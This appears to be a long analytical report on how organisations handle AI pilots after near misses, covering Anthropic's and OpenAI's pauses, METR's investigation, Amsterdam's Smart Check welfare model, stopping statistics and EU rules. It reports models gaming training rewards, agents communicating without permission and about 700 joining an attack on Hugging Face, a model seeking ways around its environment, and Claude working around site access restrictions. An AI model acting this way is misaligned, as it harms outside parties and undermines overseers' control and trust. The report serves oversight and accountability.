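Anthropic had slowed down earlier in the year without a public accident to prompt it. In February it noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required each one it fixed to pass a new review before going back into use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job.

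These are good examples of acting on a near miss, because Anthropic made a definite sacrifice to deal with a problem that had not yet hurt anyone. These steps didn't prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and OpenAI had a similar gap. Both companies had watched the activities they considered most dangerous more closely than the tests meant to measure the danger.

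Anthropic was less open about its summer pause while it was happening. On August 19, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training for several weeks, so the pause was probably under way or had just ended when Axios published its article.

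*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the summer's incidents, but in October it still imposed another restriction by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

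This was a stronger response than OpenAI's on June 27, although the known harm was small in both cases. Like removing the token at PocketOS, it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. However, tests on copies of websites may not show how Claude behaves on real ones. The response also doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday internal use, where some of the unintended actions had happened.

### Whether improvised pauses are enough

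Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Gizmodo accused the companies of supporting a coordinated slowdown only in words while they kept training and releasing models.

Competition is one reason to want something more predictable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at the time. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated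 pacing as soon as possible.

The other reason is that outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts. Utah's contract with Doctronic at least publicly stated how many cases physicians must review in each phase. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether its largest run was on hold, and probably few people outside Anthropic knew about its pause before the company announced it.

OpenAI's argument for learning through limited use is good but incomplete. No fixed set of tests can reveal everything a new model will do, so a company should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to pause. Limited use of the long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company improved its safeguards before it restored access. If a rule had forbidden all use until the model was proven safe, those failures might have gone undiscovered until it had many more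 users.

But the argument holds only if somebody is watching, the company can stop in time and its mistakes don't harm outsiders. The evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach did not meet these conditions. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the safeguards it uses for released products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Its reasoning monitors weren't running, and the breach harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

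Learning through use also requires teams to share what they learn. OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before July 20, so by July 7 it had probably learned that a persistent model may look for ways around its environment. It still restarted the cybersecurity evaluations without the monitoring it had built for the long-running model.

The critics are right that improvised pauses are inadequate, but agreeing on a coordinated system could take years, and companies don't have to wait for it. After each improvised pause, they can set a rule for the next one, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute limit. Before a pause ends, they could also publish what evidence would justify a restart. This would reveal few trade secrets and make it harder to lower the standard when a launch date is close.

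### What outside investigators were allowed to ask

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to examine the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

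OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed with them on seven questions. The June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue falls within those dates, but the questions were all about the models and the test, not why OpenAI's staff made that decision. The warnings in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. METR's report is valuable for understanding the agents, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

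The investigators had limited means of answering even the questions they could ask. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was also off limits to its own researchers. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR warned that its analysis agents made errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

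OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

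In OpenAI's favor, it let the investigators in voluntarily and gave them more access as the work went on. The original plan was for two days, but when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided about a thousand more records. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

It still fell well short of what METR had recommended in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

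Anthropic's later agreement with METR comes closer to this. Anthropic promised wide access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Employees who can talk freely may be able to explain who knew about a warning and why nobody acted on it, which the agents' records can't show. But eWeek reported that Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, only weeks after the institute had published its findings on Mythos 5.

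A company can always refuse an investigator it has invited, but state attorneys general have more power to compel cooperation. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those documents may include what the on-call staff wrote on June 27.

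## Amsterdam's welfare model and other abandoned systems

Most of the AI systems described so far went back into use after a close call, usually with a new restriction. Amsterdam instead ended its pilot of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, for good in November 2023, after running nearly 1,600 real applications through it.

The harm at stake was wrongful investigation rather than injury. Investigators can demand an applicant's bank statements, call them in for questioning or visit their home unannounced, and payments they badly need may be delayed. The pilot may have caused some of this harm because it used live applications, but the city avoided much more, since it had planned to screen every future applicant this way.

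### How Smart Check picked applications

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Amsterdam's Smart Check project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and got unusual access to the model and its results. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over a similar system. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

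Amsterdam wanted to avoid such a disaster and to improve on its caseworkers' screening. A caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, sending fewer people to investigators while finding a larger share of the applications with errors. Finding errors early can also help applicants, who have to repay any excess benefits. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to prevent such debts. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

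The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which makes it easier for people to see how the model reached a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went for further scrutiny. According to *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department made the final decision.

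The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had made more mistakes with one group, the model could learn to flag people in that group more often. The past cases were also very different from ordinary applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

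### Which kind of fairness to measure

In 2022 the city tried the first version of the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also had to decide what to count as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures of bias for the first version, and the results did not all support the same conclusion.

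| Measure | What it asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical parity | What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

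Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, which is higher for Dutch applicants. This can happen because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data merited investigation. When groups differ like that, no model that wrongly flags people can equalize all four measures.

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That is a sensible choice for this harm, but an honest applicant might care more about the false positive rate, which is their own chance of being wrongly flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones on the city's measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate.

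The first version also wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organizations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The team corrected the model by changing the weight of past cases in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

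### The results of the live pilot

The city then used the corrected model on live applications for a few months in 2023. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Caseworkers' errors had been biased against the same groups.

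The city's account is more favorable than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports concluded in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that the model was "both biased and ineffective."

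The size of the pilot may explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women, or 18 more. A model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap that large by chance about 15% of the time. The actual numbers may have been more conclusive, especially for nationality, where Lighthouse Reports describes the gap as substantial.

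The disagreement about effectiveness is harder to resolve because it depends on what caseworkers would have done with the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes in its technical account that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two directly. If so, the city could see how often the model's flags were wrong, but it had to compare that rate with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. It would have been better to have caseworkers screen at least some of the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

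The model probably flagged too many applicants because it was trained on cases in which errors were common, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

### Why the city could stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The council agreed the following April.

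Choosing its measures in advance helped the city. It wanted better detection, a smaller proportion of false positives, less bias and a more transparent process. It had also defined bias before the live results came in, which made it difficult to pick a more favorable definition afterward. But the city doesn't seem to have set a pass mark. Groot Wassink's stated reason for ending the pilot was that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, a condition that neither a pilot of this size nor the caseworkers could have met.

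Because the city had tested its caseworkers earlier, it could compare the model with them and not only with an ideal of perfect fairness. The caseworkers could resume screening immediately. City staff had built the model, so no vendor stood to lose a sale.

Groot Wassink was publicly accountable for the decision. He told the council a few months later that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. After the childcare scandal, continuing the pilot was probably a bigger risk to his reputation than ending it. A project manager who has promised that a pilot will succeed usually has the opposite incentive. Political accountability can still lead to a bad decision, since an official who fears a scandal may also end a pilot that deserves more time.

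Critics had objected for almost two years by then. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included people on benefits, told the city to stop the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women. De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023, a few weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement.

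The critics didn't prevent the pilot, but they had predicted the kind of failure that occurred, so the city could hardly treat it as a surprise that needed another year of study. Elected council members, by contrast, heard about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot began. In January 2024 the council abolished the Participation Council. The city government's stated reason was that the arrangement was not working properly, and it promised a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its notice doesn't mention Smart Check.

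The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Experiments on sunk costs suggest that such spending makes people reluctant to stop, but the city still ended the project. The sum was less than three months of the projected savings, so finishing the model would have been well worth it if the model had worked, but the pilot gave little sign that it would produce those savings. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, was more concerned about what else the money could have bought, such as more staff to talk to people in person.

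### The case for another year

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not "definitely" say the model didn't discriminate, but he and some colleagues wanted to keep testing and refining it for perhaps 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to go back to caseworkers, who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

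This is a good answer to Groot Wassink's stated reason. It is odd to reject a model because it might discriminate against women, then replace it with a process that the city had found in its own test to be biased against them. Another year at the same pace would also have produced better evidence. With roughly 5,000 more applications, chance alone would produce a gap like the one in the illustration only about 1% of the time.

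But the extra data would have done little to address de Zwart's worry about small groups, because even several thousand applications may include only a few dozen migrant mothers from one neighborhood. Testing each new correction to the model would also have required fresh data. And the extra year would have burdened applicants, who had already asked the city, through the Participation Council, to stop.

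The city could have taken a middle course by returning to its 2022 method, in which the model scored applications in the background and experts rechecked them without consequences for anyone. That would have supplied much of the evidence de Koning wanted without exposing applicants to more wrongful investigations. The case for ending live use was strong, but ending the research too made sense only if the city had better uses for its staff.

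Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of people on benefits. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. By 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, had said "Niente, zero, nada" to any return to using AI to evaluate applicants.

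Berkers's objection still needs an answer, because ending the pilot did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times. A 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a more promising plan to pilot random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion. Without random checks, the city learns only about people whom caseworkers already suspect and can't tell whether everyone else makes just as many errors.

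### Why other organizations abandon AI systems

Amsterdam was unusual in giving up a system publicly, after years of open argument. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organizations in general abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. It reviews about 160 sources, including academic papers, journalism and industry reports, sorts the reasons into six categories, and applies these categories to two sets of real cases.

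The first set of cases came from AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, of which 143 described the organization's response with a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". Chappidi and Singh removed 52 that didn't involve an AI system or in which the organization had not really abandoned it, leaving 91. For the second set, they surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 systems their organizations had abandoned and five they thought should have been. Most cases had more than one reason.

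| Reason | 91 cases from AIAAIC | 17 cases from the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organizational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

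Some counts in the paper's text differ from these by a few cases, but the main contrast is clear. Ethical concerns appear in nearly nine in ten of the public cases and in fewer than two in ten of the survey cases. Much of this gap probably exists because the people describing the cases could see different problems. A journalist can find out that a model discriminates, but seldom hears that the team ran out of labeled data. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had been deployed, compared with 85% of the public cases.

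An organization may also give only some of its reasons for abandoning a system. Critics said that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Smart Check would fit at least three of the categories, since it was biased, performed poorly and had determined opponents.

Most people in the survey reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all. One had warned a client that the system might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product. These accounts are valuable because such decisions rarely become public. But we can't tell from them how common any of this is, because the 28 participants were volunteers recruited through professional networks.

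The study's main limitation for understanding pilots after a near miss is that Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that an organization had fixed or reinstated. They did not count Uber's test cars as abandoned after the death in Tempe, because Uber later resumed testing in Pittsburgh. They also did not count HireVue's job-screening software, because the company dropped facial analysis and kept the rest. This rule makes sense in a study of abandonment, but it would exclude most of the systems described so far. The study also includes few pilots, since only about five of its 91 systems ended at that stage.

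### What organizations do after an incident

A second 2026 study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, includes responses short of abandonment. The researchers collected 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, with one news article for each. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and could classify 6,893 entries.

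They started from a list of ways to reduce AI risk drawn up at MIT, and found that it missed much of what people do after something has gone wrong. They therefore added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial

These four categories made up about 37% of the labels in each of the two smaller databases and 42% in the OECD's. Between 77% and 80% of the classified entries had at least one label from these categories. Entries averaged about three and a half labels, so a single event often produces several kinds of response. In Baltimore County, for example, Omnilert's statement that its product had worked as intended might count as denial, the district's retraining as an ordinary safety measure, and the students' lawsuit as legal action.

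These percentages combine restrictions on the AI system with lawsuits, compensation and denials, some of which may have left the system running unchanged. They therefore don't show how often somebody restricted the system after an incident. The labels also cover responses by courts and regulators as well as by the organization using the system. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded the responses that news articles reported, including promises, and did not check whether anyone carried them out or whether they worked.

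### How often a near miss ends a pilot

Nobody knows how often a near miss ends a pilot, and the rate can't be estimated even roughly from these studies. The 91 abandoned systems make up about 4% of AIAAIC's entries, but most of those entries are neither near misses nor pilots. The repository also overrepresents scandals, so it leaves out hospitals that quietly drop a tool after problems and those that quietly keep using it.

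A made-up example shows how misleading the 4% could be. Suppose 1,000 pilots have a near miss and organizations end 300 of them. One in 100 of the ended pilots becomes public, which makes three cases. One in ten of the other 700 becomes public because the system stays in use and later causes a scandal, which makes 70. A database of the public cases would show that organizations ended about 4% of the pilots, when they ended 30%. With other assumptions, the true figure could just as easily be lower than the database's figure.

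A pilot can end without a death, an injury or a court order, as Amsterdam's did. The survey suggests that many AI projects end for ordinary reasons such as bad data or a lack of money, so an organization that ends a pilot after a near miss may have had other reasons to stop. Many of the public cases involved ethical concerns, but this doesn't show that such concerns usually lead organizations to abandon a system, because the study left out public systems that faced them and stayed in use.

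A better estimate would require listing pilots when they start, before anyone knows which will go wrong. The Dutch Algorithm Register is a step toward such a list, because it includes systems still in development and keeps the entries of those that have ended. Smart Check's entry lists it as "out of use", with an end date of September 2023. The entry omits the city's reason for stopping and still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than a staff member.

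## Rules for suspending and restarting a pilot

No pilot can rule out a harm completely, however long it runs without trouble, so none could have given Amsterdam the certainty it wanted that Smart Check did not discriminate. A pilot can only show that a harm is probably rarer than some limit, which can be found with a short calculation.

### What a harmless record proves

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance, p, of doing harm, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that a single use does no harm is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses in a row do none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a harmless record would be. Statisticians often draw the line at results with a 5% chance, so the highest plausible p is the one that satisfies

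(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n independent uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n.

If physicians in Utah's pilot had checked 250 renewals and found none of them harmful, the rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. This is an upper limit, so the true rate would probably be lower. But at 1.2%, a service that handled 10,000 renewals would produce 120 harmful ones. Physicians would need to check 3,000 renewals and find none harmful to lower the limit to one in 1,000, and 30,000 to lower it to one in 10,000.

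Waymo's first 25 ticketed passes of stopped school buses in Austin injured nobody. From that record, an exact calculation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 11% on the chance that a pass injures someone.

An injury rate of 11% is almost certainly far too high. The Austin school district's cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and if 11% of those injured someone, there would be almost 800 injuries a year. The 25 Waymo passes prove very little by themselves, but the district also knows how passes by human drivers usually end. How much that reassures anyone about Waymo depends on whether its cars pass buses at similar speeds and brake as readily.

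Both bounds also assume that the events are independent, which they probably aren't. If 60 of the 250 renewals are for the same cholesterol tablet and the patients give nearly identical answers, the AI will probably handle all 60 the same way. If the 250 renewals amount to only 50 independent tests, the upper bound rises from 1.2% to about 6%. Waymo's cars share their software, so several passes in similar traffic may also count as one test.

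Software changes also shrink the sample. If Doctronic had updated its AI after 200 clean renewals, only the last 50 would be direct evidence about the new version. In Austin, at least seven of the illegal passes came after Waymo had finished installing its update, and seven passes without injury are consistent with a chance of injury of up to 35% per pass. Counting only those seven is probably too strict, because the update changed when the cars pass a bus and may not have changed how well they brake for a child. An organization can count older evidence if it can explain why the change doesn't affect the danger it is measuring.

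The effect of repeated attempts on a restart test is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital requires 250 cases without a failure before restarting a tool, and the tool fails in 1.2% of cases. The tool has about a 5% chance of passing. If the vendor makes a useless fix after each failed attempt and tries again with 250 new cases, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is more than 20%.

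*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The classic estimate, from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 400 test cases reveal six kinds of failure that each occur once, the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind is about 6/400, or 1.5%.

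A developer who keeps checking such a figure and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks, so testing can end when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their method gave tighter bounds than a simple correction of the classic estimate. It could suit a company deciding whether to restart a coding agent, but the basic version assumes that the test cases come independently from a fixed mix of tasks.

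### Comparing the options in numbers

An upper bound on the rate of harm doesn't settle whether to continue, because that also depends on how bad the harm is and what stopping would cost. The expected harm per use is

near-miss rate × chance that a near miss does harm × size of the harm

The near-miss rate here must include dangerous errors that cause harm. Pilots usually provide the least information about the chance that such an error causes harm. After a single near miss that ended without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 95%. An organization therefore has to estimate it from other sources, such as the record of similar human errors.

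Take the hospital's drafting tool again, with 2,000 lists a month, two of them dangerous, and doctors who catch either nine in ten of these or only half. Before the near miss, the hospital thought the two catch rates equally likely. The other figures are made up too:

- One in ten dangerous lists that a doctor signs leads to serious harm, which the hospital values at $1 million.
- When doctors write the lists themselves, their mistakes cause expected harm of $30,000 a month.
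- The tool saves doctors' time worth $25,000 a month.
- For $15,000 a month, a pharmacist could read every list that includes a high-risk drug, and would catch nine in ten of the dangerous lists that doctors sign.

The near miss should raise the hospital's estimate of how often its doctors miss dangerous lists. Doctors who miss half of such lists are five times as likely to sign one as doctors who miss one in ten, so the odds are now five to one that the hospital's doctors miss half. The hospital should therefore expect them to sign 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.2, or about 0.87, dangerous lists each month. The expected harm per list is 0.87/2,000 × 1/10 × $1 million, or about $43.

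Continuing the pilot also provides information, which makes a wrong decision about wider use less likely. Suppose this information is worth $20,000 a month if a pharmacist reads every high-risk list. If the pharmacist reads only one list in 20, as now, it is worth perhaps $1,000 a month.

| Per month | Continue unchanged | Restrict (pharmacist reads high-risk lists) | Pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
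| Expected serious harm | −$87,000 | −$9,000 | −$30,000 |
| Pharmacist's extra time | $0 | −$15,000 | $0 |
| Doctors' time saved | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Value of information | $1,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total | −$61,000 | $21,000 | −$30,000 |

Restricting comes out best, even for someone who considers only the first row because they refuse to trade patients' health for doctors' time. Part of its advantage comes from the pharmacist rather than the tool, since a pharmacist reading the doctors' own lists would also catch mistakes.

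The value in the information row is small for continuing unchanged because the pharmacist checks only one list in 20. At that rate, the pharmacist would find a dangerous list that had been signed about once every two years.

The result also depends on the hospital knowing how often the tool makes dangerous errors, which it doesn't on the day of the near miss. If the true rate were ten times higher than assumed, restricting the tool would lose $57,000 a month and pausing it would be better. Pausing costs about $1,700 a day more than restricting, so a three-day pause while someone reads the signed lists would cost about $5,000 more, a low price for finding out whether the error rate is that high.

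### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medicine has dealt with similar decisions for decades. In a large drug trial, an independent data monitoring committee reviews how the treatment groups compare while the trial is running. The doctors treating patients and the company paying for the trial usually don't see these comparisons. The committee typically includes physicians and a statistician with no financial stake in the drug, and at planned intervals it recommends that the trial continue, change or stop.

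The committee uses thresholds that the trial's designers set before it began, because checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist has about a 14% chance of finding one at least once in five looks. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a popular solution, which requires very strong evidence early on and only slightly stronger evidence than usual at the end. With five looks, a trial stops at the first only if chance alone would produce so large a difference no more than about five times in a million. At the last look, the threshold is about 4%.

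Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because it would be wrong to keep exposing patients to a drug just to be certain it hurts them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives. In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs, including flecainide, which Utah later proposed removing from its list of drugs for AI renewals. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the extra deaths on the patients' heart disease.

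Stopping too early is also a mistake. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that were not. The trials stopped early showed considerably larger benefits on average, partly because a trial is most likely to cross the stopping threshold when luck has exaggerated the effect. Similarly, stopping a trial early because of a few unlucky harms can lead researchers to abandon a good treatment.

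The hospital can calculate the chance of both kinds of error before its pilot starts. Over three months, doctors who catch nine in ten dangerous lists would sign an average of 0.6 dangerous lists, and doctors who catch half would sign an average of three. These are the chances that different rules would stop the pilot, assuming a pharmacist reads every signed list.

| Stop after | If doctors catch nine in ten | If doctors catch half |
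| --- | --- | --- |
| One signed dangerous list | 45% | 95% |
| Two | 12% | 80% |
| Three | 2% | 58% |

No threshold avoids both errors, but the hospital can use different counts for different decisions. It could suspend the pilot after one signed dangerous list, since a false alarm delays the pilot by only a few days, and end live use after two unless it has found and fixed the cause. The table also shows that the share of lists checked matters as much as the threshold. If the pharmacist reads only one list in 20, a rule that stops the pilot after one signed dangerous list has a 14% chance of catching the doctors who miss half.

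Clinical trials also treat a pause as routine. In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid vaccine trials worldwide after one participant developed an unexplained neurological illness. Nobody had to prove that the vaccine was dangerous or declare it a failure first. The British trial restarted within a week, and the American one in late October.

An AI pilot can copy the independent committee, advance thresholds and lower standard of proof for harm used in drug trials. But it often lacks a control group, as Amsterdam's apparently did. More importantly, a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while a vendor may change an AI system every few weeks. An organization can ask the vendor to freeze the version during the pilot, or count evidence separately for each version. Freezing makes the results easier to interpret but may delay a safety fix, so the contract should allow urgent fixes and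 require new tests after them.

A hospital can run the same record through its AI tool a hundred times to see whether an error happens again. It can also test an updated version on every case that went wrong before, with no risk to anyone. This is a large advantage over drug testing, where doctors can't give the same patient the same drug twice to see whether the harm recurs.

### Duties to report and duties to stop

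A stopping rule that an organization writes for itself is easy to waive, as NASA did with its launch constraint on the O-rings. Law is harder to waive, but most AI laws on the subject require somebody to report an event, not to stop using the system. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Duty to report | Duty to stop | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations using high-risk AI must report risks and serious incidents | Suspend use if the system may present a risk | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
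| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Developers must report serious incidents in real-world tests | Reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the test | Since August 2, 2026, though the definition of "high-risk" applies later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers must report serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days | None, but they must investigate and take corrective action | As for Article 60 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Recommends telling those affected | Recommends stopping when risks are unacceptable | Voluntary |
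| US federal rules on high-impact AI | Mainly internal records and public inventories | Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply | In force, with an exemption for pilots |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of the most capable models must report critical safety incidents | None after an incident | California's is in force, the others start in 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* is the most relevant to a pilot because it covers deployers, the organizations that use an AI system. It requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system and tell the provider and the national authority "without undue delay" if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The provider is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The risk can be to health, safety or fundamental rights, and under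 EU product law it must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose.

This duty can apply even if nobody is harmed, so the methotrexate list could oblige a European hospital to suspend the tool and tell the authority. But the duty covers only risks from using the system according to its instructions, so a hospital could argue that the tool was fine and the doctor had failed to check the list. Article 26 also doesn't set out what must happen before use resumes.

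Deployers don't have to comply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A city that introduced a model like Smart Check in 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before Article 26 could require it to suspend the model.

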